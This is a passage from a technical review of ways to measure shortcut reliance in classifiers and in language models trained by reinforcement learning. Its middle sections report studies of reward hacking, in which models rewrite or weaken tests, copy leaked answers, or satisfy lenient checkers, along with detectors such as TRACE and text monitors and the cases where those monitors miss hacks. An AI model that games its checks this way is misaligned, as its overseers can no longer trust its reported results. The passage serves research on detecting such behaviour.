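| Block | Harm avoided if only this block is clean (encoding) | Harm caused if only this block is skewed (forgetting) |
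|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.4% | 0.2% |
| 2 | 9.8% | 0.6% |
| 3 | 16.9% | 1.8% |
| 4 | 46.1% | 2.7% |
| 5 | 66.0% | 5.1% |
| 6 (head) | 2.7% | 0.3% |

No block accounts for all the harm in either column. The first column adds up to 144% and the second to 11%, as we would expect if the shortcut depends on several blocks working together. Keeping either block 4 or block 5 clean interrupts much of the process, so the same harm is counted for both. One skewed block among clean ones can do little harm. The other designs gave similar results, although in ConvNeXt-T keeping a single block clean avoided 76% of the harm.

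Tsoy and Konstantinov also enlarged the lower part one block at a time. The location of the encoding depended on the cue. In one transformer, the second and third blocks contributed 80% of the digit encoding. For gender in the celebrity photographs, the fifth block contributed about 60% in all four designs.

Between 67% and 88% of the forgetting appeared when they added the head. "Forgetting" is an odd word for this, because the head's share is the harm that disappears when only the head is trained on clean data. For ResNet-18 with digits, the head's share is about 16 of the 21 points, in line with the large gains from balanced heads in the previous section.

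The reverse hybrid, with a skewed head on clean lower blocks, did almost no harm with digits or bird backgrounds. With celebrity photographs, it caused at most 17.5% of the total harm. But when Deng and colleagues trained a new skewed head on a group DRO backbone, worst-group accuracy fell by more than half. The results probably differ because group DRO had trained its backbone on skewed data, in which gender helped to predict hair colour, while Tsoy and Konstantinov trained their lower blocks on clean data, in which keeping the cue had no such benefit.

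These scores describe a training recipe, because the method has to train new networks and can't examine an existing one. They may still help in choosing a remedy. They helped predict which blocks would benefit from a higher or lower learning rate, but not which would benefit from a change in weight decay, the penalty on large weights.

### What the internal tests add to a flip test

If an experimenter can cleanly add and remove a cue, a flip test shows whether the cue changes the answer. State replacement needs the same pair of pictures and can't find an influence that the flip test missed, since withdrawability is undefined when the cue has no effect, but it does show where the influence travels. Direction removal requires labels for the cue but no edited inputs, so researchers can use it for cues that are hard to edit, such as a person's gender in a photograph.

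None of these tests can show that a network is free of the shortcut. A removal may miss a copy of the cue, and a hybrid with low error may still respond to the cue in ways that don't change its accuracy. The scores also depend on the chosen layer, region or division into blocks, so they don't give a single measure of reliance that we could compare across networks.

With a planted cue, however, the flip test can check direction removal. In the two-feature network, changing the square switches s between 1 and −1, which flips the answer whenever u lies between −w and w. Removing the direction sets s to zero, which flips the answer only if the square had outweighed the evidence from the animal. On a balanced test set, this is true of half the pictures whose answers flip when the square changes. So if changing the square flips 40% of answers, removing its direction should flip about 20%. A much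 lower figure suggests that the removal missed part of the cue, and a much higher one suggests that it also removed information about the animal.

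## Language models trained on rewards with a loophole

Unlike the classifiers discussed so far, which learned from labelled examples, a language model trained by reinforcement learning learns from its own attempts. It writes several answers to a problem, a program scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring answers more likely. The program usually gives an outcome reward, which depends only on the result, such as whether the final number is right or the code passes its tests.

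Here the planted shortcut is a loophole, usually a leaked answer or a weak checker. An attempt that uses the loophole gets the same reward as one that solves the problem, so training reinforces both. Researchers call using such a loophole reward hacking.

### Proxy reward minus true reward

The most direct outcome score compares the proxy reward, which the model receives in training, with the true reward, which only a real solution earns. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) introduces a task in which a program can compute both exactly. The model must combine a few given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target, but it can also edit the problem statement and the test that checks the solution. The proxy reward is 1 if the test, as the model left it, passes, and the true reward is 1 if the model's expression solves the original problem. An attempt counts as a hack if its proxy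 reward is 1 and its true reward is 0.

With R̂ for the proxy reward and R for the true one, the average gap between them is

$$E[\hat R]-E[R] = P(\hat R=1, R=0) - P(\hat R=0, R=1).$$

Suppose that out of 100 attempts, 60 earn both rewards, 25 earn only the proxy, 5 earn only the true reward and 10 earn neither. The 25 that earn only the proxy are hacks, but the gap between the average proxy reward (85%) and the average true reward (65%) is 20 points. The gap is smaller because five attempts solve the problem but fail the test, perhaps because the model broke the test, and these offset five of the hacks. The gap can therefore understate the share of hacks but can't overstate it.

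The hack rate also depends on which attempts go into the denominator. In the example, it is 25% of all attempts, or 29% of the 85 that earned the proxy reward. Khalifa and colleagues use the second version when they test their models on ordinary programming problems, because otherwise a model that fails every test would appear to have a hack rate of zero. But this version gives a higher rate when a model solves fewer problems honestly, even if it hacks equally often. A model that hacks on 10 of 100 attempts has a rate of 11% if it solves 80 problems honestly, and 50% if it solves only 10. Reporting both rates avoids confusing a weak model with one that hacks often.

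When Khalifa and colleagues trained eight models directly by reinforcement learning, only two learned to exploit the loophole. They then gave models that had resisted it preliminary training on about 15,600 worked solutions from a stronger model, 1.2% of which happened to be hacks, and several of these models learned to hack as well. One of them, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, ended with a hack rate of 96.3% when it always wrote the most likely next word, and 85.0% when it chose words at random according to their probabilities. Because the sampling setting alone changed the rate by about 11 points, a published hack rate is hard to interpret without it.

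In most tasks the true reward is harder to obtain. Researchers often approximate it with hidden tests, but code that passes the visible tests and fails the hidden ones may just contain a bug. On the programming problems, Khalifa and colleagues had another language model check whether the code had been fitted to the visible tests. For one model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, 4% of the solutions that passed the visible tests were flagged as hacks before this training and 41% after it. The checker's agreement with human labels was moderate to substantial, so these rates are less exact than those on the arithmetic task.

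Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026), in *BAITBENCH*, compared the gap with judges' verdicts on hacking on a larger scale. They asked seven agents, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, to build prediction models from data containing a shortcut that raised the public test score but not the hidden one. Nobody had trained the agents on these loopholes. Language models acting as judges classified 57.1% of runs as hacks. On the tasks scored by accuracy, the median drop from the public score to the hidden one was 25 points for hacks and half a point for other runs. The hidden score was also lower in 69% of the other runs, so only the size of the gap separated the groups. The judges had seen the hidden scores, so their agreement with the gap isn't independent evidence. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) describes how to avoid using judges by planting hacks that a program can detect with certainty.

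When the loophole is a weak checker, the researcher can grade each answer twice, once with that checker and once with a sound one. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026) does this with puzzles in which a model should find a general rule. Some models instead list the right label for each case, which satisfies the ordinary checker. A stricter checker requires the answer to hold in logically equivalent versions of the puzzle, where such a list fails. The paper reports this shortcut in reasoning models trained by reinforcement learning, such as GPT-5, but not in models such as GPT-4.5. The two groups differ in many other ways, so the paper's training experiments are better evidence. In those experiments, training with the ordinary checker produced the shortcut, and training with the stricter one eliminated it.

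### What counts as a hack

A hack detector can flag an attempt that solves the task. In *SimHack*, Deng and colleagues label every attempt as hack, correct or other. In one of their two coding environments, the model can supply a check of its own work, and the detector flags any attempt whose check is too lenient, even if the code is right. Countdown-Code's definition would not count an attempt with correct code and a lenient check as a hack, since it earns both rewards.

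| Attempt | Proxy reward | True reward | *Countdown-Code* definition | *SimHack* label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solves the task, leaves the check sound | 1 | 1 | not a hack | correct |
| Solves the task, weakens the check | 1 | 1 | not a hack | hack |
| Fails the task, passes a weakened check | 1 | 0 | hack | hack |
| Fails the task and the weakened check | 0 | 0 | not a hack | hack |
| Fails the task, leaves the check sound | 0 | 0 | not a hack | other |

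Countdown-Code's definition measures how much unearned reward the model gets, and SimHack's measures how often it tampers. In SimHack's other environment, the prompt shows a few of the test cases, and code counts as a hack only if it passes all of these and none of the hidden tests. A partly correct program that passes a few hidden tests counts as "other". This definition is much narrower, so the hack rates for SimHack's two environments are not comparable.

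Counting failed hacks matters because they can precede successful ones. Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, trained two small models on coding problems whose tests the models could rewrite. In roughly the first ten training steps, the models rewrote the tests in many attempts but earned little reward, because their own solutions couldn't pass the new tests. They then mostly tried to solve the problems without tampering. After about 25 steps, they returned to rewriting tests, this time with checks that always passed. This sequence appeared in all five runs of each model. In the early steps, the gap between proxy and true reward would have been small even though tampering was already common.

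When the models returned to hacking, if at all, depended on how much reward they could get without using the loophole. On easier problems, one of the two models never went back to hacking. When Wu and Tang limited how many correct attempts could contribute to each training update, both models went back to it sooner. The hack rate therefore depends partly on the problems. Wu and Tang also measured the hack rate with the loophole open and coding skill with it closed, so that hacks couldn't inflate the skill score.

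### The step at which half the attempts are hacks

SimHack's authors summarise a whole training run by its onset. If H_t is the share of attempts at step t that are hacks, the onset is

$$t_{50} = \min\{t : H_t \ge 0.5\}.$$

Onset measures how quickly hacking takes over, not how high the hack rate gets. A run that levels off at 55% can have the same onset as one that reaches 100%.

Onset is also a noisy measure. Deng and colleagues ran each of eight training recipes ten times and used five runs of each recipe to predict the median onset of the other five. The predictions were off by 24% on average, and by 45% for a recipe that left the problems most prone to hacking until last. Their simulator, fitted to runs of a smaller model, did better, with an average error of 11%. Both methods had zero error for one recipe with a low learning rate, probably because its runs never reached the threshold.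 In such cases, Deng and colleagues record the last training step as the onset, so a median is hard to interpret without knowing how many runs reached the threshold.

The hack rate before training didn't determine the onset, since some models that hacked more at the start took longer to reach the halfway point. Letting a model make more attempts per problem could make the onset earlier, presumably because a rare hack is more likely to appear among 64 attempts than among 16.

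### Removing the hint and replacing it

If the loophole is a hint that leaks the answer, the experimenter can change the hint and measure how accuracy changes. Suppose a model solves 50% of problems without a hint. When given a hint, it copies the hint on 70% of problems, regardless of their difficulty, and solves half of the rest.

| Hint | From copying | From solving | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
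| Right | 70% | 15% | 85% |
| None | 0% | 50% | 50% |
| Wrong | 0% | 15% | 15% |

Removing the hint lowers accuracy by 35 points, and replacing it with a wrong one lowers accuracy by 70. The second drop matches the share of problems on which the model copies the hint. The first is half as large because the model could have solved half of those problems without the hint.

In general, let k be the share of problems on which the model copies, s its accuracy on the rest, and s₀ its accuracy without a hint. Then

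$$\text{right}-\text{wrong} = k, \qquad \text{right}-\text{none} = k+(1-k)s-s_0.$$

If s and s₀ are equal, the effect of removal shrinks to k(1 − s), so a strong model looks less reliant than a weak one that copies equally often. Removal can also exaggerate reliance. Suppose the same model had always trained with hints and solved only 5% of problems without one. Removing the hint would then lower its score by 80 points, which is more than the share of problems on which it copies, because the model lacks the skill to solve most problems without a hint.

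Replacing the hint is a flip test in which the leaked answer is the shortcut, and it has the usual limits of flip tests. A model may copy right hints but notice that some wrong ones are absurd, in which case the 70 points would underestimate the model's reliance on the hint. The wrong hints should therefore look as plausible as the right ones.

Whether researchers remove the hint or replace it with a wrong one also affects which answers they call hacks. In the example, the model answers 85 of 100 problems correctly with the right hint. If it solves the same problems every time it tries, 35 of these 85 answers (41%) count as hacks when researchers remove the hint, and 70 (82%) when they replace it. Wang and colleagues, who planted leaked answers in math problems, use wrong hints because this test is stricter. *When Confidence Rises Too Early* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) removes the hint,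 so it doesn't count an answer as a shortcut if the model copied it but could have worked it out by itself.

Random variation between attempts can also produce false labels. If a model ignores hints and has a 50% chance of solving each problem on each attempt, half of its right answers would turn wrong on a second attempt, whatever hint it received. A test with a single retry would label those answers hacks. Several attempts per problem, or the same control with a clean twin, would reveal this error.

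*Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* (Wang, Pham and colleagues, 2026) reports both kinds of accuracy for a model trained on math problems with leaked answers. The model answered 67.9% of problems correctly with the right hint, but only 5.7% correctly under both a right and a wrong hint. In the terms of the example, it copied on about 62% of problems and solved about 15% of the rest. A model trained without the leak reached 48.4%. The low 15% may mean that training on the loophole kept the model from learning the task, or that the model copied less on problems where the hint would have helped less. A test without hints would help show which explanation is right.

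### Sound reasoning and the route to the answer

These models usually write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before answering. They sometimes mention a hint in this text, but the text doesn't reliably show whether they used the loophole, because a leaked answer in the prompt can influence every word they write. A model that calculates 48 may write the same derivation as one that takes 48 from the prompt and then writes steps leading to it.

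A model's reasoning can also be sound even when a shortcut determines its answer. In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) trained models on multiple-choice math problems in which the right answer was always option A. When they then shuffled the options, one small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, chose A 99% of the time and got about 26% right. Yet its reasoning often reached the right number before it chose the wrong option.

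Mishra and colleagues call this decoupling and measured it in two ways. A program compared the last number in the reasoning with the right answer, and a language model judged whether the reasoning supported the right solution. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, decoupling occurred on 29% of all problems by the first method and 43% by the second. The model was wrong on about 74% of problems, so its reasoning was right in roughly 39% or 58% of its failures, depending on the method. The methods differed more for Qwen2.5-3B, at 19% and 66%, which shows that the measured rate depends heavily on how one judges what the reasoning supports. Both methods found far less decoupling in the same models trained on shuffled options, so the measurement is unlikely to explain the whole effect.

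Someone who graded only the chosen option would conclude that the model couldn't do the math, even though its reasoning would earn credit if graded alone. Comparing the reasoning with the chosen option reveals this shortcut, but it doesn't help detect reliance on a leaked answer, because there the reasoning and the final answer normally agree.

### TRACE

Wang and colleagues developed TRACE to detect hacks that leave no visible sign in the reasoning. It rests on the assumption that using a loophole takes less work than solving the problem. The test has four steps:

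1. Let the model write its full reasoning.
2. Cut the reasoning at several points, for example after 25%, 50% and 75%.
3. At each cut, make the model answer immediately, and record the average proxy reward. For math problems, Wang and colleagues sample five answers at each point.
4. Plot this reward against the share of the reasoning shown, and take the area under the curve.

If r(u) is the average proxy reward after a share u of the reasoning, the score is

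$$\text{TRACE} = \int_0^1 r(u)\,du.$$

The next table gives invented rewards for two models.

| Reasoning shown | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solves the problem | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.34 |
| Copies the hint | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.93 |

Both models earn the full reward in the end, but the model that copies could have earned most of it without any reasoning. TRACE flags an answer if its area exceeds the average for the same model before reinforcement learning. Wang and colleagues assume that the model didn't hack at that stage.

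They compared TRACE with a text monitor, a larger language model that reads the reasoning and looks for signs of cheating. They usually scored both with F1, which combines the share of flagged answers that are hacks with the share of hacks that get flagged. A perfect detector scores 1. On math problems with a leaked answer, TRACE came close to 1.0 and the monitor levelled off at about 0.7. On coding problems, TRACE scored 0.6 and the monitor less than 0.1.

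An F1 of 0.7 can be a weak result. Flagging every answer gives an F1 of 0.67 if half the answers are hacks, and 0.89 if 80% are. F1 scores from datasets with different shares of hacks therefore can't be compared directly.

The test sets may also have made the task easier. In one comparison, the hacks all came from models trained with a loophole and the honest answers from models trained without one, so any difference between the models could help the detector. In others, all the answers came from one model, but many of the honest ones were for problems without a hint. A detector could do well there by detecting that a hint was present, even if it couldn't tell whether the model had used it. Only some of the honest answers were for problems with a hint, which are the hardest to classify.

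TRACE did detect one loophole that is hard for a text monitor to catch. When the checker accepted any negative number, some models reasoned normally and then put a minus sign before the final answer. These models also gave negative answers when forced to stop early, and those answers earned the proxy reward.

The method fails completely when the model writes no reasoning. This happened with the smallest model on coding problems with a weak checker, and Wang and colleagues had to leave it out. There are several less obvious limits:

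- The area depends on how much the model writes *after* finding the answer. If an honest model solves a problem in 300 words and spends another 700 checking it, immediate answers start to succeed at 30% of the text, and the area is about 0.7. Wang and colleagues suggest measuring this on clean problems and adjusting the threshold.
- If the model can solve the problem without written reasoning, or guess from a few options, it will earn the reward early whether or not there is a loophole.
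- If the model already used hints before training, the threshold will be too high.
- If developers penalised high scores during training, Wang and colleagues expect that the model would learn to use the loophole only after writing its full reasoning.

The experiments also suggest that a text monitor and TRACE suit different loopholes. When the leaked answer was given as a calculation, the model tended to write it out, and the largest monitor caught more of the hacks. A model can use a plain leaked answer without writing any working, which leaves little in the text for a monitor to detect.

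### Early confidence

TRACE needs the reward at every cut, which researchers may not have when they examine a finished model. In *Self-Commitment Latency*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2026) use the model's final answer instead. They cut the reasoning at regular intervals, force the model to answer five times at each cut, and record when at least four of the five answers match the final one.

The researchers ran a small model on 50 school math problems, each with and without the right answer as a hint. The model settled on its final answer after a median of 73% of its reasoning without the hint, compared with 3% with it. The AUC for telling the two conditions apart was 0.88, and 0.93 for the 40 problems that the model got right both times. But the hint stayed in the prompt when the model had to answer early, so the answer was available from the start. The result shows that the method detects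 an available answer, which isn't quite the same as detecting reasoning written for show. The researchers also hadn't trained the model on the loophole.

Zhang and colleagues made the test much cheaper by not sampling any answers. At the end of each reasoning step, they prompt the model to answer and look at the probabilities it gives to the possible next tokens, the words or word fragments it writes one at a time. Their measure of confidence is the negative entropy,

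$$C = \sum_i p_i \log p_i,$$

where p_i is the probability of token i. C is zero if the model is certain of the next token and becomes more negative as the probabilities spread out. As in TRACE, the score is the area under the curve, so high confidence early in the reasoning suggests a shortcut. The table gives F1 scores for models trained from Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct.

| Task and loophole | Text monitor | TRACE | Early confidence |
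|---|---|---|---|
| Math, leaked answer | 0.62 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Math, weak checker | 0.60 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Code, leaked answer | 0.38 | 0.66 | 0.75 |
| Code, weak checker | 0.52 | 0.74 | 0.80 |

Early confidence was as good as TRACE on math, somewhat better on code, and about 15 times faster. Zhang and colleagues chose the thresholds for both methods using labelled validation data, which someone facing an unknown loophole wouldn't have. Their version of TRACE may also differ from the original. On the math tasks, its AUCs are the same, to three decimals, as those of a measure that only checks whether sampled answers agree.

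The results depend heavily on how confidence is measured. Zhang and colleagues also tried the probability that the model gave to the *correct* answer. This had an AUC of 0.95 with a leaked answer in math, but only 0.10 with a checker that accepted any multiple of five, because the hacking model had settled early on a wrong answer that the checker would accept. Reversing the score would have separated the groups well in the second setting, but one would have to know the type of loophole to know whether to reverse it. Asking the model how confident it was gave AUCs of 0.41 and 0.48 in the same two settings, slightly worse than guessing.

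Entropy avoids this problem because it doesn't refer to any particular answer. But it covers only the first token, and a model's predictions can be much less certain later in a program than at the start. This may be one reason the method, like the others, did worse on code.

### Gradient fingerprints

Wang, Pham and colleagues use a different signal, the gradient. For each piece of reasoning, they calculate how a small set of added weights would have to change to make that text more likely, and compress the result into a short list of numbers. They hypothesize that hacks and honest solutions change the weights in different directions. A standard algorithm sorts the lists into two clusters. Someone then inspects the 16 most typical examples in each cluster and decides which cluster contains the hacks. In the experiments, a language model did this.

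On coding problems, the method's F1 was around 0.8, compared with 0.6 for TRACE and 0.1 for a text monitor. On math problems, it detected hacks early in training, when TRACE reached at most 0.53. It also did better than probes on the model's internal features at most training steps. The comparison with TRACE isn't quite even, because TRACE had no labelled examples. The third task, a multiple-choice logic test, had no leak. GPT-5 labelled an answer as a hack if its reasoning didn't support the right choice, so the result on this task concerns lucky guesses more than planted loopholes.

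The clustering performed worse once more than 90% of the answers were hacks, because the algorithm tends to form clusters of similar size. It would also return two clusters for a model that never hacks, and the inspector would have to notice that neither contains any hacks.

Researchers who planted a loophole can test for it directly by changing the hint or the checker, and all these detectors take their labels from such tests or from a judge. The detectors are mainly useful for finding loopholes that nobody knows about. Wang and colleagues tested TRACE for this purpose by leaking answers in about a quarter of the training data. They sorted the responses into two clusters by TRACE score and asked a language model what distinguished them. It identified the source of the leak, a problem number that contained the answer. Clusters based on the text monitor's labels didn't reveal it.

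### Grading the reasoning steps

Another approach is to reward the reasoning itself. Uesato and colleagues (2022) used school math problems to compared rewards for final answers with feedback on individual steps. Both gave similar accuracy on the final answers, but the researchers needed feedback on the steps, or a learned grader that imitated it, to reduce the number of right answers reached through wrong steps. Later researchers trained models to grade each step, and these models inherit mistakes in the judgments they are trained on.

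A flawed grader is itself a loophole. Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, using rules that allow or block a request according to ten features, such as the user's role and the tool requested. A language model had to explain each decision by naming the features responsible. Because the rules are programs, the researchers could calculate exactly which features mattered and give every explanation a true score between 0 and 1. This tests the reasons a model cites, which are simpler to grade than the steps of a long solution.

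| Reward in training | Reward from the grader at the end | True score at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Exact score for the reasons | same as the true score | 0.87 |
| Right decision only | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| Named features are enough to fix the decision | 0.94 | 0.67 |

The true score before this training was 0.73. Rewarding only the decision taught the model almost nothing, because nearly every attempt already had the right decision. In 137 of 150 training steps, all attempts earned the same reward, which left the model nothing to learn from. The grader in the last row ignored superfluous features, and the model learned to add them. In one case it named eight features when only three mattered.

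The final gap of 0.27 between that grader's score and the true score overstates what the model learned to exploit, because the grader was lenient from the start. On explanations written to test it, it was already off by 0.24 on average. The fall in the model's true score from 0.73 to 0.67 is better evidence, and so is its lower score compared with the model trained on exact scores. In ten further runs with other models and settings, training with the lenient grader always gave worse results than training with the exact one, by more than two standard errors in seven runs, but the size of the harm varied.

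Even the exact score compares the explanation with the reasons behind the *rule's* decision. A model could guess the decision from one feature, then name the right three features and get full marks. To find out which features the model used, the experimenter would still have to change the features and see whether the model's decision changed.

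## Where the scores agree and where they part

The behavioural scores rank the four invented models differently. In the next table, familiar accuracy is accuracy on data with 95% aligned examples, and the gap is how far accuracy drops from that level on a balanced test.

| Model | Familiar accuracy | Gap to balanced test | Worst-group accuracy | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 0 points | 90% | 0% |
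| B | 95% | 18 points | 57% | 40% |
| C | 57% | 0 points | 57% | 0% |
| D | 77% | 0 points | 77% | 40% |

Someone who chose by familiar accuracy would pick B, the only model that consistently follows the square. The gap separates B from the other models but doesn't separate A, C and D from one another. Worst-group accuracy doesn't separate B from C, and the flip rate doesn't separate B from D or A from C. Used together, worst-group accuracy and the flip rate separate all four models.

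### Net and gross effects

Model D has a gap of zero because an accuracy difference measures only the shortcut's net effect. When the square in 100 pictures is changed to point to the right animal instead of the wrong one, 20 of D's answers go from wrong to right and 20 from right to wrong. Accuracy stays at 77%, but the flip rate counts all 40 changed answers.

On matched pairs, where each input has an aligned and a conflicting version, the net effect can't exceed the flip rate. For input i, let uᵢ be 1 if the model gets the aligned version right and 0 otherwise, and let vᵢ be the same for the conflicting version. Then

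$$|a-c| = \left|\frac1N\sum_i (u_i-v_i)\right| \le \frac1N\sum_i |u_i-v_i| \le F.$$

The first inequality holds because positive and negative terms can cancel in the sum on the left but not in the one on the right. The second holds because the two answers must differ if one is right and the other is wrong. The proof applies only to matched pairs. With separate sets of pictures, a − c can exceed the flip rate by chance or because one set has more pictures from a difficult class.

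Ok, Park and Lee (2026), in *One Bias Score, Two Factors*, state the same inequality for multiple-choice tests, where the order of the options plays the part of the shortcut. They also split a common bias score into the flip rate and a measure of how strongly the changed answers favour particular positions. We can split the signed flip rate in a similar way:

$$t-w = F \times \frac{t-w}{t+w}.$$

With two classes, the fraction is 1 for model B, whose flips all go toward the shortcut, and 0 for model D. A small accuracy difference can therefore come from few flips or from many in both directions.

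Such cancelling also occurs in real models. In *Robustness of LLM-Generated SystemVerilog Assertions to Semantics-Preserving RTL Transformations*, Aditi (2026) had two language models write formal checks for 40 small hardware programs, then gave every variable a neutral name, which leaves the program's logic unchanged, and scored the same 295 items again.

| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Items that changed |
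|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 69.8% | 68.8% | 21 | 18 | 13.2% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite | 53.9% | 63.7% | 31 | 60 | 30.8% |

For the first model, accuracy changed by one point, while 13.2% of the items switched between right and wrong. The second model's accuracy rose by nearly ten points, but it missed 19.5% of the items it had previously got right. The last column leaves out changes from one wrong answer to another, so the share of changed answers may be higher. Nobody planted a shortcut here, and Aditi doesn't claim to know why the names mattered.

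If a mark on the scan corrects as many diagnoses as it spoils, the two effects cancel in the overall error rate. This makes no difference to a hospital that cares only about that rate, but the patients with spoiled diagnoses are worse off. *What's the Harm?* (2022) makes the same point about treatments and policies, which can harm a sizeable group even when their average effect is zero.

### What group accuracies reveal about flips

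Someone who has only group accuracies can't calculate the flip rate, but can narrow it down. A flip leaves at least one of the two versions wrong, so there can't be more flips than wrong answers. With two classes, a flip also leaves one version right, so there can't be more flips than right answers. Together with the previous inequality, this gives

$$|a-c| \;\le\; F \;\le\; \min(a+c,\; 2-a-c).$$

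| Model | a | c | Possible flip rates | Actual flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 90% | 0% to 20% | 0% |
| B | 97% | 57% | 40% to 46% | 40% |
| C | 57% | 57% | 0% to 86% | 0% |
| D | 77% | 77% | 0% to 46% | 40% |

The bounds are informative for B but nearly useless for C. They also show that high worst-group accuracy limits how many answers can flip. If every group scores at least 95%, at most 10% of answers can flip.

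These are a special case of older bounds from causal inference. *Probabilities of Causation* (2013) explains that frequencies alone don't determine how many individuals respond to a cause, but do limit the number. *Causality in the Can* (2024) gives the limits, crediting them to Tian and Pearl. In our notation, the share of inputs that flip toward the shortcut lies between max(0, a − c) and min(a, 1 − c). These bounds are the tightest that a and c alone allow. They apply to separate sets of pictures only if the sets don't differ in anything else, as when the experimenter assigns the squares at random within each class.

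Extra information about the inputs can tighten these bounds, and *What's the Harm?* uses the characteristics of individuals this way. Suppose model D follows the square only in bright photographs and does the opposite only in dark ones, and half the photographs are bright. Its accuracy in bright photographs is 97% on aligned examples and 57% on conflicting ones, and the figures are reversed in dark photographs. The difference is 40 points in each half, so the flip rate must be at least 40%. But the experimenter has to think of splitting the data by brightness, which a flip test doesn't require.

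### What the invariance theorems imply

For tasks like sheep and cows, where the label affects the input, the condition that Veitch and colleagues derive for an invariant model is independence from the shortcut within each label. If the accuracies within a label differ by more than sampling error, the model isn't invariant. Their theorem also covers tasks in which the input affects the label, as a review's text affects how many readers find it helpful:

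- If a common cause links label and shortcut, the answers must be independent of the shortcut overall. Comparing accuracies within labels would then be the wrong test, because an invariant model can fail it.
- If the link comes from how the examples were selected, the condition within labels applies again, provided that the link is purely spurious. This means that the part of the input unaffected by the shortcut would be enough to predict the label if the link were absent.

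The theorem doesn't work in reverse, as model D shows. Fawkes and Evans (2023), in *Results on Counterfactual Invariance*, prove that for a model with two possible answers, no set of such independences bounds how often the answer changes with the shortcut. They sort inputs by how the model would respond to each shortcut value. For sheep, there are four kinds of input: the model always answers "sheep", always answers "cow", follows the square, or does the opposite. If accuracy is the same with and without the square, the last two kinds must be equally common, but the independence doesn't determine how common they are.

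Their most extreme example amounts to a model that combines the square with a hidden coin toss. It follows the square on heads and does the opposite on tails. It gets 50% right in every group, so its answers are independent of the square, yet changing the square changes every answer.

This is consistent with the bounds in the previous table. Independence implies only that a and c are equal, but the range of possible flip rates also depends on their level. At 50%, the flip rate can be anything from zero to 100%. At 77%, the method of Fawkes and Evans gives the same upper limit of 46% that we found for model D.

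*When Does Group Invariant Learning Survive Spurious Correlations?* (Chen, Xiong and colleagues, 2022) proves that the independence is enough to make a model's predictions invariant to an intervention on the shortcut, provided that the core feature and the shortcut are independent among examples with the same label. In that setting, if group accuracies are equal within each label, overall accuracy stays the same when the shortcut's link to the label changes. Model D, for example, scores 77% at every alignment rate. Individual answers may still flip, because "invariant" here describes the distribution of answers.

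Anthis and Veitch (2023), in *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness*, show that when selection creates the link between label and attribute, equal rates within each label are equivalent to invariance. They assume a purely spurious link and no causal effects that exactly cancel. Model D violates the second assumption.

Fawkes and Evans show that, among all discrete causal models that satisfy the independences, those with exact invariance have measure zero, so a random choice would practically never produce one. This answers the argument that exact cancelling might be too much of a coincidence to worry about, because by their count invariance is the unlikely case. Neither argument establishes what a trained network does, because training doesn't choose models at random. A network that never learned the square has no effects that need to cancel.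 But if a training method only pushes group accuracies together, model D meets its objective as well as an invariant model does.

Veitch and colleagues tested this in practice by planting a shortcut in product reviews. They replaced common words such as "the" with odd tokens such as "thexxxxx", so that the tokens carried information about the review's score. They then trained the language model BERT with a penalty for differences in the distribution of its outputs between reviews with and without the tokens, among reviews with the same label. The penalty never used two versions of the same review, so a network like D could have satisfied it. Even so, swapping the tokens flipped only 1.4% of the predicted labels at the best setting, with little loss of accuracy on familiar data. With a penalty that ignored the label, and so didn't match how the data arose, at least 2.8% flipped. In this experiment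 at least, training produced a network closer to A than to D.

### HullProbe's test on planted shortcuts

Mohammad and Younis compared flips with worst-group accuracy more systematically. To check HullProbe, they used the tinted hulls described earlier and a second kind of planted shortcut, in which they replaced the ship's hull with one of two donor hulls. Each donor hull accompanied one of the two classes of ship in 90% of the training images. They trained 45 networks, using three pairs of donor hulls, five training methods and three repetitions of each combination. They then swapped one donor hull for the other and counted how often each network's answer changed.

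The correlation between flip rate and worst-group accuracy was −0.94. The 45 networks aren't independent, since they share shortcuts and training methods. But the correlation was between −0.93 and −0.96 within each pair of hulls, and resampling whole training runs gave a 95% interval from −0.96 to −0.92.

| Training | Tinted hulls: worst group | Tinted hulls: flips | Flips if the tint caused every error | Donor hulls: worst group | Donor hulls: flips |
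|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 37% | 39% | 46% | 20% | 56% |
| Equal group sizes | 42% | 34% | 41% | 24% | 50% |
| Extra weight on early mistakes | 41% | 34% | 42% | 25% | 53% |
| Group DRO | 60% | 20% | 25% | 47% | 27% |
| Balanced head | 73% | 12% | 16% | 65% | 12% |

The middle column is our own calculation. The flip rate for tinted hulls covers only images that a network first classifies correctly. Suppose that a network gets every aligned image right, gets a share c of conflicting images right, and errs only by following the tint. On a balanced test its flip rate must then be

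$$\frac{1-c}{1+c}.$$

Using worst-group accuracy for c gives values four to eight points above the measured ones. Ordinary mistakes could explain the difference, since they lower worst-group accuracy without adding flips. Much of the agreement between the scores is therefore arithmetic. When networks read the core feature about equally well and differ mainly in how often they follow one shortcut, either score nearly determines the other.

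The same is true of the invented models. If we vary only how often model B follows the shortcut, its worst-group accuracy and flip rate have a correlation of exactly −1. Across models A to D, which differ in skill and in the direction of the effect, the correlation is only −0.23. Mohammad and Younis's experiment was closer to the first case, because all the networks had the same design and starting point, and the researchers chose training methods to remove reliance to different degrees. A planted cue also tends to push answers one way, because the training data reward only that direction.

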